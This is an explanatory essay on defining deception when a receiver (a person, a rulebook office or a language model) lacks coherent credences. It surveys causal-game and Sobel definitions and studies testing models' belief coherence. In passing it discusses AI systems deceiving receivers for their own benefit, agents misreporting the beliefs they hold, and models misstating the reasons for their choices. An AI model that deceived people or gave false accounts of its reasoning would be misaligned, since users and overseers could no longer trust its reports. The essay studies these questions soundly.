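# How to judge whether a receiver without coherent beliefs has been deceived

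## What the definitions require of a deceived receiver

Deception, roughly, is getting someone to believe something false. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have tried to define it exactly, but they disagree about many things, including whether the deceiver has to intend it, whether a gesture or silence can deceive as a statement can, and whether the victim has to lose anything. Nearly all of their definitions involve a sender, the agent that may be deceiving, and a receiver, who ends up with a false belief or at least a worse one than it could have had.

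Most definitions of deception presuppose that there is an answer to whether the receiver believes a given claim, though they differ in how much else they presuppose. Usually the answer is clear. If a man tells his neighbour that a closed bridge is open, and she believes him, she has a false belief. It is less clear whether a receiver believes a claim when it rates both the claim and its denial as likely.

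### False beliefs and intentions

An old definition of deceiving is "to cause to believe what is false". *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts that critics found it too broad because it includes accidents. A guide who misreads the map and sends walkers up the wrong valley has caused a false belief, but few people would say he deceived anyone. Many philosophers therefore added that the deceiver must intend the false belief, and some added that the deceiver must know or think it is false.

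*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson, in which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that it does not itself hold. The deceiver does not have to believe the claim is false. A seller who has no idea whether a car is sound, but intentionally persuades a buyer that it is, has deceived the buyer if the car turns out to be faulty.

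Some writers on AI leave intention out of their definitions of deception because nobody is sure what it would mean for a program to intend something. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses a functional definition: an AI system deceives when its signals lead a receiver to form incorrect beliefs and to act on them in ways that benefit the system, regardless of what happens inside the system. This definition still requires the receiver to have beliefs.

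### Credences and coherence

Beliefs come in degrees, and two of the terms for this will be needed throughout. Take a buyer looking at a used car that is either sound or faulty (the figures here are made up for illustration). Before the seller speaks, the buyer has a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, a credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The seller says, "It has never given any trouble." The buyer reckons that sellers of sound cars say this nine times in ten and sellers of faulty cars six times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence on new evidence, the credence in "sound" becomes

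0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6,

and the credence in "faulty" becomes 0.4. That pair of numbers is the buyer's posterior, the probability distribution over states of the world that a receiver holds after a message.

The buyer's credences are coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. With two states, this requires only that neither number is negative and that the two add up to 1. A second buyer hears the same words and ends up with credences of 0.8 in "sound" and 0.4 in "faulty". These are incoherent because they add up to 1.2. If this buyer bets according to these credences, it will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the car is sound and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the car is faulty. It will then have spent $1.20 for a guaranteed return of $1.

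### The causal definition

Ward and colleagues made Carson's definition computable by expressing it in a structural causal game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced this framework, which combines the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models with game theory.

Such a game is a graph whose nodes are variables of three kinds. Chance variables stand for facts about the environment, decision variables for what the agents do, and utility variables for what each agent gains or loses. Arrows show which variables influence which, and what each agent can observe when it decides. An agent's policy sets the probability of each of its actions given what it observes. Once every agent has a policy, the graph is an ordinary causal model with one probability distribution over all its variables. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when no agent could raise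 its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

The word "structural" refers to a further assumption, that a variable's parents in the graph and a noise term together determine its value. This allows counterfactual questions about a particular occasion, such as what an agent would have done had it seen something else. To answer one, one updates the noise terms on what actually happened, changes the variable in question, and works out what follows.

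By definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses "observed" where the earlier paper has "know", which makes it clearer what to vary. Without the second condition, an agent that does the same thing whatever happens would count as believing everything.

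Intention gets a similar treatment. An agent intends to influence a variable if influencing it was the reason for the agent's decision, so that if the effect had been in place already, the agent would have decided otherwise. A sender then deceives a receiver about a proposition when three conditions hold:

1. The sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the proposition, and the proposition is false.
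3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

Ward and colleagues apply this to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or holds off. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target holds off, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

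In one Nash equilibrium of this game, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. Neither side gains by deviating. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get 1 by retreating because the target would then attack. Since the target sees a defence every time, it learns nothing from it, and its credence that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. Holding off therefore gets the target 0.9 on average, while attacking would get it 0.1.

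Suppose now that the signaller is weak. To test whether the target believes "the signaller is strong", we compare what it does with what it would do if it could observe the signaller's strength directly. It would hold off if it saw that the signaller was strong and attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. In fact it holds off, so it acts as though it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have acted differently had it seen a weak one. Both halves of the belief clause therefore hold, and the target's belief is false because the signaller is weak.

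The other conditions are also met. If the target were certain to hold off, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so it defends because of the effect on the target. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not respond to the proposition, and it does not count as believing itself strong. It also does not count as believing itself weak, even though it has seen its own type, because the test detects only beliefs that affect what the agent does.

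Two further examples show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine forms a false belief. The sender did not intend to cause that belief, so this is not deception. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate sincerely but wrongly calls it in. He intends the player to believe the call, but he believes it himself, so the third condition is not met.

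Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure that checks intention, belief and truth in every possible setting of the game and returns "deceptive" if any setting meets all the conditions. In the war game, the setting with a weak signaller meets them all.

The belief clause requires a settled fact about what the receiver does in the actual case, what it would do on seeing that the proposition is true, and what it would do on seeing that it is false. The clause does not include credences. The target's credence of 0.9 matters only because it explains why a target that maximises expected utility holds off attacking. With these payoffs, any credence above 0.5 would have had the same effect, though with other stakes the same 0.9 might have led to an attack. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs, and that a yes-or-no notion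 of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

### Sobel's definition

The economist Joel Sobel instead defines deception in terms of degrees of belief. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) models a sender who observes the true state of the world, θ, and sends a message, m, to a receiver, who then makes a decision. Each message induces a posterior in the receiver, written μ(·|m), and μ(θ|m) is the credence that posterior gives to the true state.

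Sobel considers calling a message deceptive whenever it leaves the receiver less than certain of the truth, and rejects this as too broad, since in most interesting situations nobody ends up certain. He compares messages with one another instead. A message m is deceptive in state θ if there is some other message n, with μ(θ|n) above 0, such that

μ(·|m) = pμ(·|n) + (1−p)ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that gives the true state probability 0. In words, the beliefs that m induces are what one gets by taking the beliefs that n would have induced and diluting them with something wholly wrong.

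Since ρ assigns the true state zero probability, p must equal μ(θ|m)/μ(θ|n), the factor by which credence in the true state shrinks. This leads to an easier test, Sobel's Proposition 2, which divides each state's probability after m by its probability after n. The message m is deceptive if and only if the true state has the smallest ratio for some n that induces different beliefs and gives the true state positive probability.

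With two states, this amounts to asking whether some other message would have left the receiver with a higher credence in the truth. The condition is more demanding with three states. Suppose the car has a cracked engine, the other possible fault was a worn gearbox, and the seller can send one of three messages, n, m or k. The numbers are again only an illustration.

| State | After n | After m | Ratio m/n | After k | Ratio k/n |
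|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.65 | 3.25 |
| Worn gearbox | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cracked engine (true) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The message m is deceptive because the true state has the smallest ratio, 0.5. One can also check the definition directly, with p = 0.5 and a ρ that gives 0.9 to "sound", 0.1 to "worn gearbox" and nothing to the truth. The message k leaves the buyer with the same credence in the truth, 0.30, but is not deceptive, because it shrinks the credence in the gearbox fault proportionally more. This result is less strange if one considers a mechanic who only has to choose which of the two parts to open. That mechanic is better off with k, which puts the odds at 6 to 1 for the engine, than with n, which puts them at 3 to 1.

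By Proposition 3, a sender with a finite number of messages always has a strategy that is not deceptive. In each state, the sender can pick a message that gives the true state the highest credence any message can give it, so p never falls below 1. Sobel thinks any definition of deception should guarantee that senders can avoid deceiving, which seems right.

In the war game, the two definitions agree. A target that attacks on seeing a retreat must have a credence of at least 0.5 that a retreating signaller is weak, while a defence leaves its credence that the signaller is weak at 0.1. So for a weak signaller, defending is deceptive in Sobel's sense too. The definitions can disagree in other cases. If a message lowers a receiver's credence in the truth from 0.99 to 0.97 without changing how the receiver acts, the message can count as deceptive under Sobel's definition, but under the causal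 definition the receiver has acquired no false belief.

### Where the posterior comes in

Sobel assumes from the start that each message induces a probability distribution. He also relies on this assumption inside the proof of Proposition 2, and it is worth seeing where. To get from the ratio test back to the definition, he sets p equal to the true state's ratio and lets ρ be what remains when one subtracts p times μ(·|n) from μ(·|m) and divides by 1−p. For this to be a probability distribution, its values have to add up to 1. What they actually add up to is

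(total credence after m − p × total credence after n) / (1−p).

If both totals are 1, this is 1. Otherwise there is no reason why it should be.

After hearing "It has never given any trouble", the incoherent buyer has credences of 0.8 in "sound" and 0.4 in "faulty". If the car is faulty, and "The gearbox slips" would have left the buyer with credences of 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio for "faulty" is 0.5 and the ratio for "sound" is 4. The seller's message is therefore deceptive on the ratio test. It is not deceptive on the definition, because ρ would have to give "sound" a probability of 1.4. The two formulations are provably equivalent for a coherent receiver, but they give different results for this buyer.

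Suppose the seller's message leaves the buyer with a credence of 0.9 in both states. The ratios are then 1.125 for "faulty" and 4.5 for "sound", and the ratio test still classifies the message as deceptive, even though the buyer is more confident of the truth than it would have been after the other message (0.9 rather than 0.8). With coherent credences, the ratios could not both exceed 1, because the credences after each message would have to total 1.

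Proposition 3 is less affected by incoherence. The argument for it from the definition requires only that the receiver have a single credence in the true state after each message, which an incoherent receiver may have. A receiver whose credence is 0.8 when the question is asked one way and 0.3 when it is asked another way has no single credence.

The μ in Sobel's definition is strictly the sender's model of how the receiver will interpret things. A sender who mistakes an incoherent receiver for a coherent one could therefore satisfy the definition even if the receiver has no posterior. But this would show only what the sender intended. Sobel notes that, once the two parties' beliefs can differ, intending to deceive is likely to be different from succeeding, and whether the sender succeeded depends on the receiver.

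### Mistaken receivers are not the problem

These definitions do not require the receiver to reason well. Sobel's definition of deception requires the receiver to have a probability distribution, but it doesn't matter how the receiver arrived at it. The beliefs need not be rational in Sobel's sense, which means that they follow by Bayes' rule from the correct prior and the sender's actual strategy.

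The clearest cases of receivers who are wrong in a perfectly orderly way come from Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*. Their agents have only coarse knowledge of an opponent's strategy. What they know is correct, but they know it as an average over situations that they ought to keep apart. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, the working-paper version, give the example of people who judge honesty by eye contact. Some encounters are strategic, in the sense that the other person stands to gain from seeming honest, and the rest are not. Honest people always look others in the eye. Manipulative people do so only in strategic encounters, where it pays. An observer who lumps all encounters together, and who knows that a share h of people are honest and a share s of encounters strategic, will on meeting a steady gaze put the probability of honesty at

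h / (h + s(1−h)).

If h = 0.5 and s = 0.2, for example, the observer's posterior probability that the other person is honest is about 0.83. But everybody makes eye contact in a strategic encounter, so the gaze provides no evidence and the correct probability is still 0.5. The observer's estimate is far too high, and the manipulator profits from the error. Yet the observer has a single definite posterior and reached it by Bayes' rule.

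The same thing happens in a two-round game of Ettinger and Jehiel's that Sobel analyses with his own definition. The Row player is either rational or coarse, with equal probability, and both types open with the move U. The Column player cannot tell Row's first-round behaviour from Row's second-round behaviour, and knows only that a rational Row plays U half the time overall. After seeing U, Column therefore puts the probability that Row is coarse at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, when it is actually 1/2. Since a coarse Row always plays U, Column now expects U again with probability 5/6 and chooses its reply accordingly. A rational Row then switches to D, and Column loses 7 points, the worst result in the game. Sobel can easily class Row's opening move as deceptive and damaging because Column's beliefs, though false, are definite.

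Sobel's definition cannot cover an incoherent receiver, even if we allow for poor reasoning, because it depends on how far the receiver's posterior is from the truth, and an incoherent receiver has no posterior. A receiver who is only mistaken does have a coherent posterior, though it is far from the truth.

### Three receivers and three readings

Three sorts of receiver make trouble, then. One has credences that contradict each other, like the buyer with 0.8 and 0.4. Another has no credences at all: a purchasing office that follows a rulebook, say, and approves any supplier whose certificate is in order. The third is a language model, which will produce a probability if someone asks for one, but whose probabilities may or may not hang together with each other and with what it does. (The evidence is mixed, though Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found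 that the most capable models they tested behave much as if they had a single degree of belief.)

We can still ask whether a sender deceived a receiver without coherent beliefs if we define what it means for the receiver to believe a claim. There are three serious candidates for this definition. On the behavioural reading, the receiver believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently had it observed the claim to be false. On the imprecise-credence reading, the receiver's belief state is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and we judge what it believes from the whole set. On the acceptance reading, the receiver believes a claim, for the purpose of judging deception, if it uses the claim as a premise across the decisions that depend on it.

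Ward and colleagues' belief clause is the behavioural reading, although they describe it as equating belief with acceptance. By acceptance they mean acting as though one were certain, and they test for it in a single decision. The acceptance reading is stricter, because a receiver can act on a claim once, when it is convenient, without relying on it anywhere else.

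## Testing whether the receiver has a coherent belief state

Finding out how coherent a receiver is requires elicitation, which means getting it to report beliefs or make choices. Answers vary a little from one occasion to the next even when nothing has changed, so it is best to ask each question several times and ignore discrepancies no larger than that variation. With people, answering one question can also affect the answer to the next. This is easier to avoid with language models, because one can ask each question in a new conversation, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* when they asked models for probabilities and for decisions.

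### Five tests

The simplest test is to ask for the receiver's credence in a claim and in its denial and see whether the two add up to 1. The buyer with credences of 0.8 in "sound" and 0.4 in "faulty" fails it. Asked directly, this buyer has a credence of 0.8 in "sound", but subtracting the credence in "faulty" from 1 gives 0.6. If believing a claim takes a credence of 0.7, the buyer believes the car is sound according to the first figure but not the second. One should first check that the two claims cover every possibility, because a buyer who thinks that a car with a worn clutch is neither quite sound nor quite faulty may reasonably give numbers that total 0.9. Passing the test shows very little, since a receiver can get the second number by subtracting the first from 1.

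The next test uses conjunctions. "The engine and the gearbox are both sound" cannot be more probable than "the engine is sound". Suppose a buyer gives the conjunction 0.5 and the claim about the engine 0.4. This is worse than giving "sound" 0.8 and "faulty" 0.4, which total 1.2. Scaling those two credences down to two thirds and one third makes them total 1 and leaves the buyer more confident of "sound" than of "faulty". Rescaling cannot fix the conjunction error, because it preserves the buyer's ranking, and no probability distribution ranks a conjunction above one of its parts.

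One can also test whether conditional and joint probabilities fit together. Imagine a buyer whose credence in "sound" is 0.6. The buyer says it would be 0.9 if the car had a full service record and 0.5 if it did not, and thinks a full record as likely as not. These answers imply a credence in "sound" of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7,

and a credence of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 that the car has a full record and is also sound. The 0.6 does not fit. This matters for deception because it obscures what a message did. If the seller's remarks leave the buyer at 0.65, they either raised the credence from the stated 0.6 or lowered it from the implied 0.7.

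A related test is to give the receiver some evidence and check whether its credence changes as Bayes' rule and its earlier answers require. A receiver that fails this test may still end up with the coherent posterior that Sobel's definition needs.

The fourth test compares reports with bets. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of a rational person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim, who will risk 6 euros to win 4 but will not accept worse odds. To run the test, one can offer the receiver a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, raise the price until the receiver stops buying, and compare that price with the stated credence. A receiver that states 0.8 but will not pay more than 50 cents fails. It may have answered carelessly, or it may dislike risk. Offering a ticket on the denial as well helps to tell these apart. A receiver with a real credence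 of 0.5 would pay about 50 cents for either ticket, while a cautious one with a real credence of 0.8 would pay less than 20 cents for the ticket on the denial. In both cases the receiver's bets may be consistent with each other. Failing this test therefore shows that the report is a poor guide to what the receiver does, but leaves open whether its actions come from a single belief.

The last test presents the same decision in different words. Smolin and Wilder wrote sets of matching prompts, some of them about whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. One prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Another is a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking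 when 4p is at least 1 − p, which means p is at least 0.2, and the third prompt leads to the same threshold. A receiver that has one credence and cares only about the average result should say yes to all three or no to all three. If it does not, that is a problem for the behavioural reading, because whether the receiver acts as though the claim were true depends on the wording.

We can't run most of these tests on the purchasing office with the rulebook, but we can send it the same certificate in two formats and see whether it approves both.

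### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

People fail all of these tests too, but we do not usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore look at all of a model's answers together. They assume the model has a single degree of belief about each case, which shows up imperfectly in everything it says and does, and test how well this assumption predicts its answers. The method has five steps.

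1. Choose cases in which something is either true or false and the model cannot be sure which. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social-science experiments in which one condition might produce a higher average result than the other.
2. Put 16 questions to the model about each case. One asks for a probability. Two ask for a rougher judgement, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or by choosing one of five ranges of probability. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision: one plain decision, and four each in the threshold, bet and cost versions described above.
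3. Assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that all 16 answers depend on z and otherwise vary independently.
4. Use some of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on z.
5. In cases kept back for testing, work out z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

Without further restrictions the third step would be empty, since a sufficiently complicated function of one number can reproduce any pattern of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder require the stated probability to scatter around z, and the chance of a "yes" to rise with z according to

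logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), with β above 0,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The model says yes half the time when logit(z) equals −α/β, which is its decision threshold, and β controls how sharply its behaviour changes there. To take made-up values, α = 1.39 and β = 1 give a threshold of 0.2, and the model says yes 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. With α = 5.55 and β = 4 the threshold is still 0.2, but now the model says yes more than 99 per cent of the time when z is 0.5.

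They fitted this separately for nine models in each domain: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. In the main analysis, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

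Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions followed z only loosely, whereas the strongest models behaved almost as if they were applying a fixed threshold to it. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more complicated curves, did not improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the one left out.

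Asking one question is easier than asking 16. For the best models, the answer to the question asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measure performance as the improvement over guessing, which scores 0.50. If the full set of answers scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the proportion would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly poorer summary of the other answers.

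Smolin and Wilder compared each model's estimated threshold with the one in its instructions, and the strongest model's came closest. Weaker models' thresholds also changed with the framing of supposedly equivalent decisions, and these models often needed more confidence to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. That seems a fair reading, because confidence went up and down together across the framings, even though a given level of confidence did not lead to the same choice in each.

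This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief about a particular event, but not that they obey the probability axioms. All 16 questions about a patient concern whether that patient has kidney disease, and none concerns the denial of that claim or a conjunction. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still give a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to 1.2. The results also leave out cases in which a model failed to answer all 16 questions in the required format. This makes little difference for most of the models, but it removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

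### Looking for credences inside the model

Another approach uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its answers. Researchers train a probe, a small statistical classifier, on these activations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models to classify statements as true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and the "neither" statements were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters and were released between February 2024 and March 2025.

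The coherence test uses pairs of statements, P and x. A probe assesses P, x and the conditional "given x, P". In the logic the test uses, the conditional is true only when P is true and x is not false, so the probability that the conditional is true cannot exceed the probability that P is true. The test has three other similar inequalities, and the probabilities are coherent if and only if they satisfy all four.

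At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and domain. But an exact test treats a discrepancy of a thousandth the same as one of a half, so Dies and colleagues also measured how far each set of nine probabilities was from the nearest coherent set. The median distance across models was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings, so each probability typically had to move by about 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. On the same kind of measure, the buyer with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 is at a distance of 0.1, since the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3.

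The researchers also tested whether beliefs held up when combined with other beliefs. They counted a belief as more stable the more often the probe still supported it conditional on other statements that the model did not reject. They then paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each, as a disagreeing user might. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The individual effects were mostly small and uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. Together, the results suggest that the probes detect something that affects the model's answers, but they would not support much of a conclusion about one belief in one model.

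A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true, which can be useful when the model's answers seem unreliable, but it cannot show by itself that the model uses this information. Yamin and colleagues point out that probes often need examples that researchers have labelled true or false, so a probe's results may partly come from the labels. Dies and colleagues describe their numbers as estimates of support rather than direct observations of the model's credences. When they tried a simpler type of probe on the same models, the measured probabilities were less coherent. To judge deception on the behavioural reading, one would also have to know that the receiver's choices depend on the information the probe found.

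Internal and verbal measures of the same receiver can disagree. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared belief changes read from inside models with the changes the models reported during games. In the early rounds, the internal changes were much closer than the reported ones to what Bayes' rule would require. Updating got worse over longer interactions.

### Evidence of incoherence

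Researchers reported in 2024 that models' stated probabilities violated the axioms of probability. Models have changed so much since then that those findings are mainly of historical interest, but more recent work has also found a good deal of incoherence.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the profit that betting against a model's forecasts would guarantee. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the buyer's two tickets, which cost $1.20 and return $1. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B made forecasts on 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. Betting against those forecasts guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the stake in 48 of the 100 combinations, at least 0.5 per cent in 15, and at least 1 per cent in 6. Rounding could have produced at most 0.005 per cent. The forecasts were therefore incoherent,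 though much less so than those of the buyer, who loses about 17 per cent.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model part of a patient's medical data, asked how likely the patient was to have diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new data would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes, and used these estimates to calculate what the second answer should have been. Every model's second answer differed considerably from the calculated one. For most models, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

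They then compared the models' stated probabilities with bets on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that thinks an event more likely than the market does should bet that it will happen. No model bet in the direction of its stated belief more than 79 per cent of the time in any experiment, and some, including the GPT models, usually bet the other way. Yet the directions of a model's bets were highly correlated, at around 85 to 90 per cent, when the instructions changed from maximising average winnings to maximising the average logarithm of winnings. This suggests that something stable other than the stated probability was guiding the bets. It need not have been a belief about the event, since a model that always bet "yes" would also be consistent.

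The design makes the betting result hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues showed the models the market's probability, stressed that the market was fair, and told the models to bet according to their beliefs. But a model might reasonably adopt the market's probability because the market is fair, and it would then have no reason to bet either way.

Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by making no assumptions about the model's preferences. They gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should be unrelated to who has the condition. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses 40 of them. If 18 of those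 40 have the condition (45 per cent), and only 12 of the other 60 do (20 per cent), the model used information in its decisions that it left out of the probability. The probability is still right on average, since 30 of the 100 patients have the condition.

They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four sets of cases. All 16 combinations of model and case set failed, though mostly by small margins. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama-4 Scout and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The decisions also generally moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama-4 Scout clearly violated this condition, on one of the four sets.

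Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the same test using z in place of the stated probability. They found that highly capable models' decisions contained very little relevant information beyond z. But z is partly inferred from those decisions, so we would expect it to leave less unexplained than the stated probability does.

Passing such a test would not prove that the receiver holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues show that a model that passes both the information test and the test of direction is indistinguishable, in the cases tested, from some roughly rational agent who holds the reported belief. They note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could still be misreporting.

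Models are less reliable about their reasons than about their probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed in four attributes, such as a drug's safety and durability. They estimated how much weight a model gave each attribute from its earlier choices, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices in new cases. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one with the largest estimated influence only about 61 per cent of the time. So a receiver's choices can be fairly systematic even when its account of them is wrong, and asking a model which premise it relied on is not a reliable way to find out.

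### How both sets of findings can hold

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they measure different kinds of coherence. Smolin and Wilder asked many questions about one event, while *Dutch Books for Language Models* tested whether forecasts on many questions were consistent with each other. A model can have a settled degree of belief on each question without those beliefs together forming a probability distribution. Yamin and colleagues similarly checked whether a model's overall probability for a condition equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient, and typically found large discrepancies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

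Much of the evidence of incoherence concerns updating, but a receiver can update badly and still have a coherent posterior. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take account of evidence and measures how far each deviates from Bayesian updating. Some were nearly Bayesian. Others appeared to follow a heuristic the model had learned, but the heuristic often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so applying Bayes' rule to it faithfully does not help.

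Whether the questions are asked in one conversation or several also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often failed to add up to 1, were higher for a narrower claim than for a broader one that includes it, or changed when the same event was described differently. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. The single conversation is usually more relevant for judging deception because that is where the sender's message arrived, though this leaves open whether the belief belongs to the model or only to that conversation. Even within one conversation, *From Drift to Coherence* found that models' beliefs drifted at first when they answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

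The prompts and the models differ as well. Pal and colleagues had models answer the diabetes question with a single letter, while Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models which did not reason first could not update accurately. But in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 did only slightly better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, so reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Capability probably accounts for some of the rest. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families before they were trained as assistants, and found that the larger and more capable ones had more coherent credences. The studies differ in several of these factors at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

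Finally, many of the failures are real but small. Hardly any receiver is perfectly coherent, and with enough data a researcher can detect almost any departure from coherence. Someone judging deception needs to know whether the departure is large enough to change the verdict.

### Three outcomes

The tests can show that a receiver is nearly coherent, that it ranks claims by confidence but doesn't follow the rules of probability, or that it has no single belief state. A receiver may be nearly coherent about one claim and very incoherent about another, so one should test it on the claim involved in the suspected deception and on similar claims for comparison.

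Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cleo, are considering the same three cars. For each car, we get three numbers from each person: their credence that the car is sound, 1 minus their separately stated credence that it is faulty, and the highest price they will pay for a ticket worth $1 if it is sound. The figures are made up.

| Buyer | Measure | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Credence in "sound" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
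| Ann | 1 − credence in "faulty" | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Ann | Highest ticket price | $0.91 | $0.68 | $0.50 |
| Ben | Credence in "sound" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 1 − credence in "faulty" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ben | Highest ticket price | $0.55 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Cleo | Credence in "sound" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cleo | 1 − credence in "faulty" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Cleo | Highest ticket price | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.65 |

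Ann is nearly coherent. Her credence that the second car is sound is between 0.68 and 0.71 however we measure it, and we can replace her credences with a coherent set close to them without changing much. Whether that is close enough depends on what we want to know. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.6, she believes that the second car is sound on every measure. If the threshold is 0.7, the answer depends on which measure we use. The strongest language models often seem to be similarly close to coherent about a well-defined claim within one conversation.

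Ben's confidence is ordered but not probabilistic. All three measures rank the cars in the same order, so we can say he is more confident about the second car than about the third. But we have no good reason to put his credence in the second car at 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.5. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models are somewhat like this, at least where their answers are not too noisy.

We can still sometimes judge whether a seller deceived Ben. Suppose the second car is faulty, and all three of his numbers for it would have been lower if the seller had said "The gearbox slips". Then the seller's actual message left Ben less confident of the truth than another message would have, which is all that Sobel's definition requires when there are only two states. With three or more states, the definition compares ratios of credences, which we can't get from Ben's ranking.

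Cleo has no single belief state. Her stated credences rank the first car highest, while the other two measures rank the third highest, and knowing one set of answers would not help us predict the others. If the pattern persists when we repeat the questions, how confident she is that a car is sound depends on how we ask. The purchasing office has no degree of confidence either, although its behaviour is orderly. To decide whether someone deceived Cleo or the office, we need an account of belief that does not start from a single degree of confidence.

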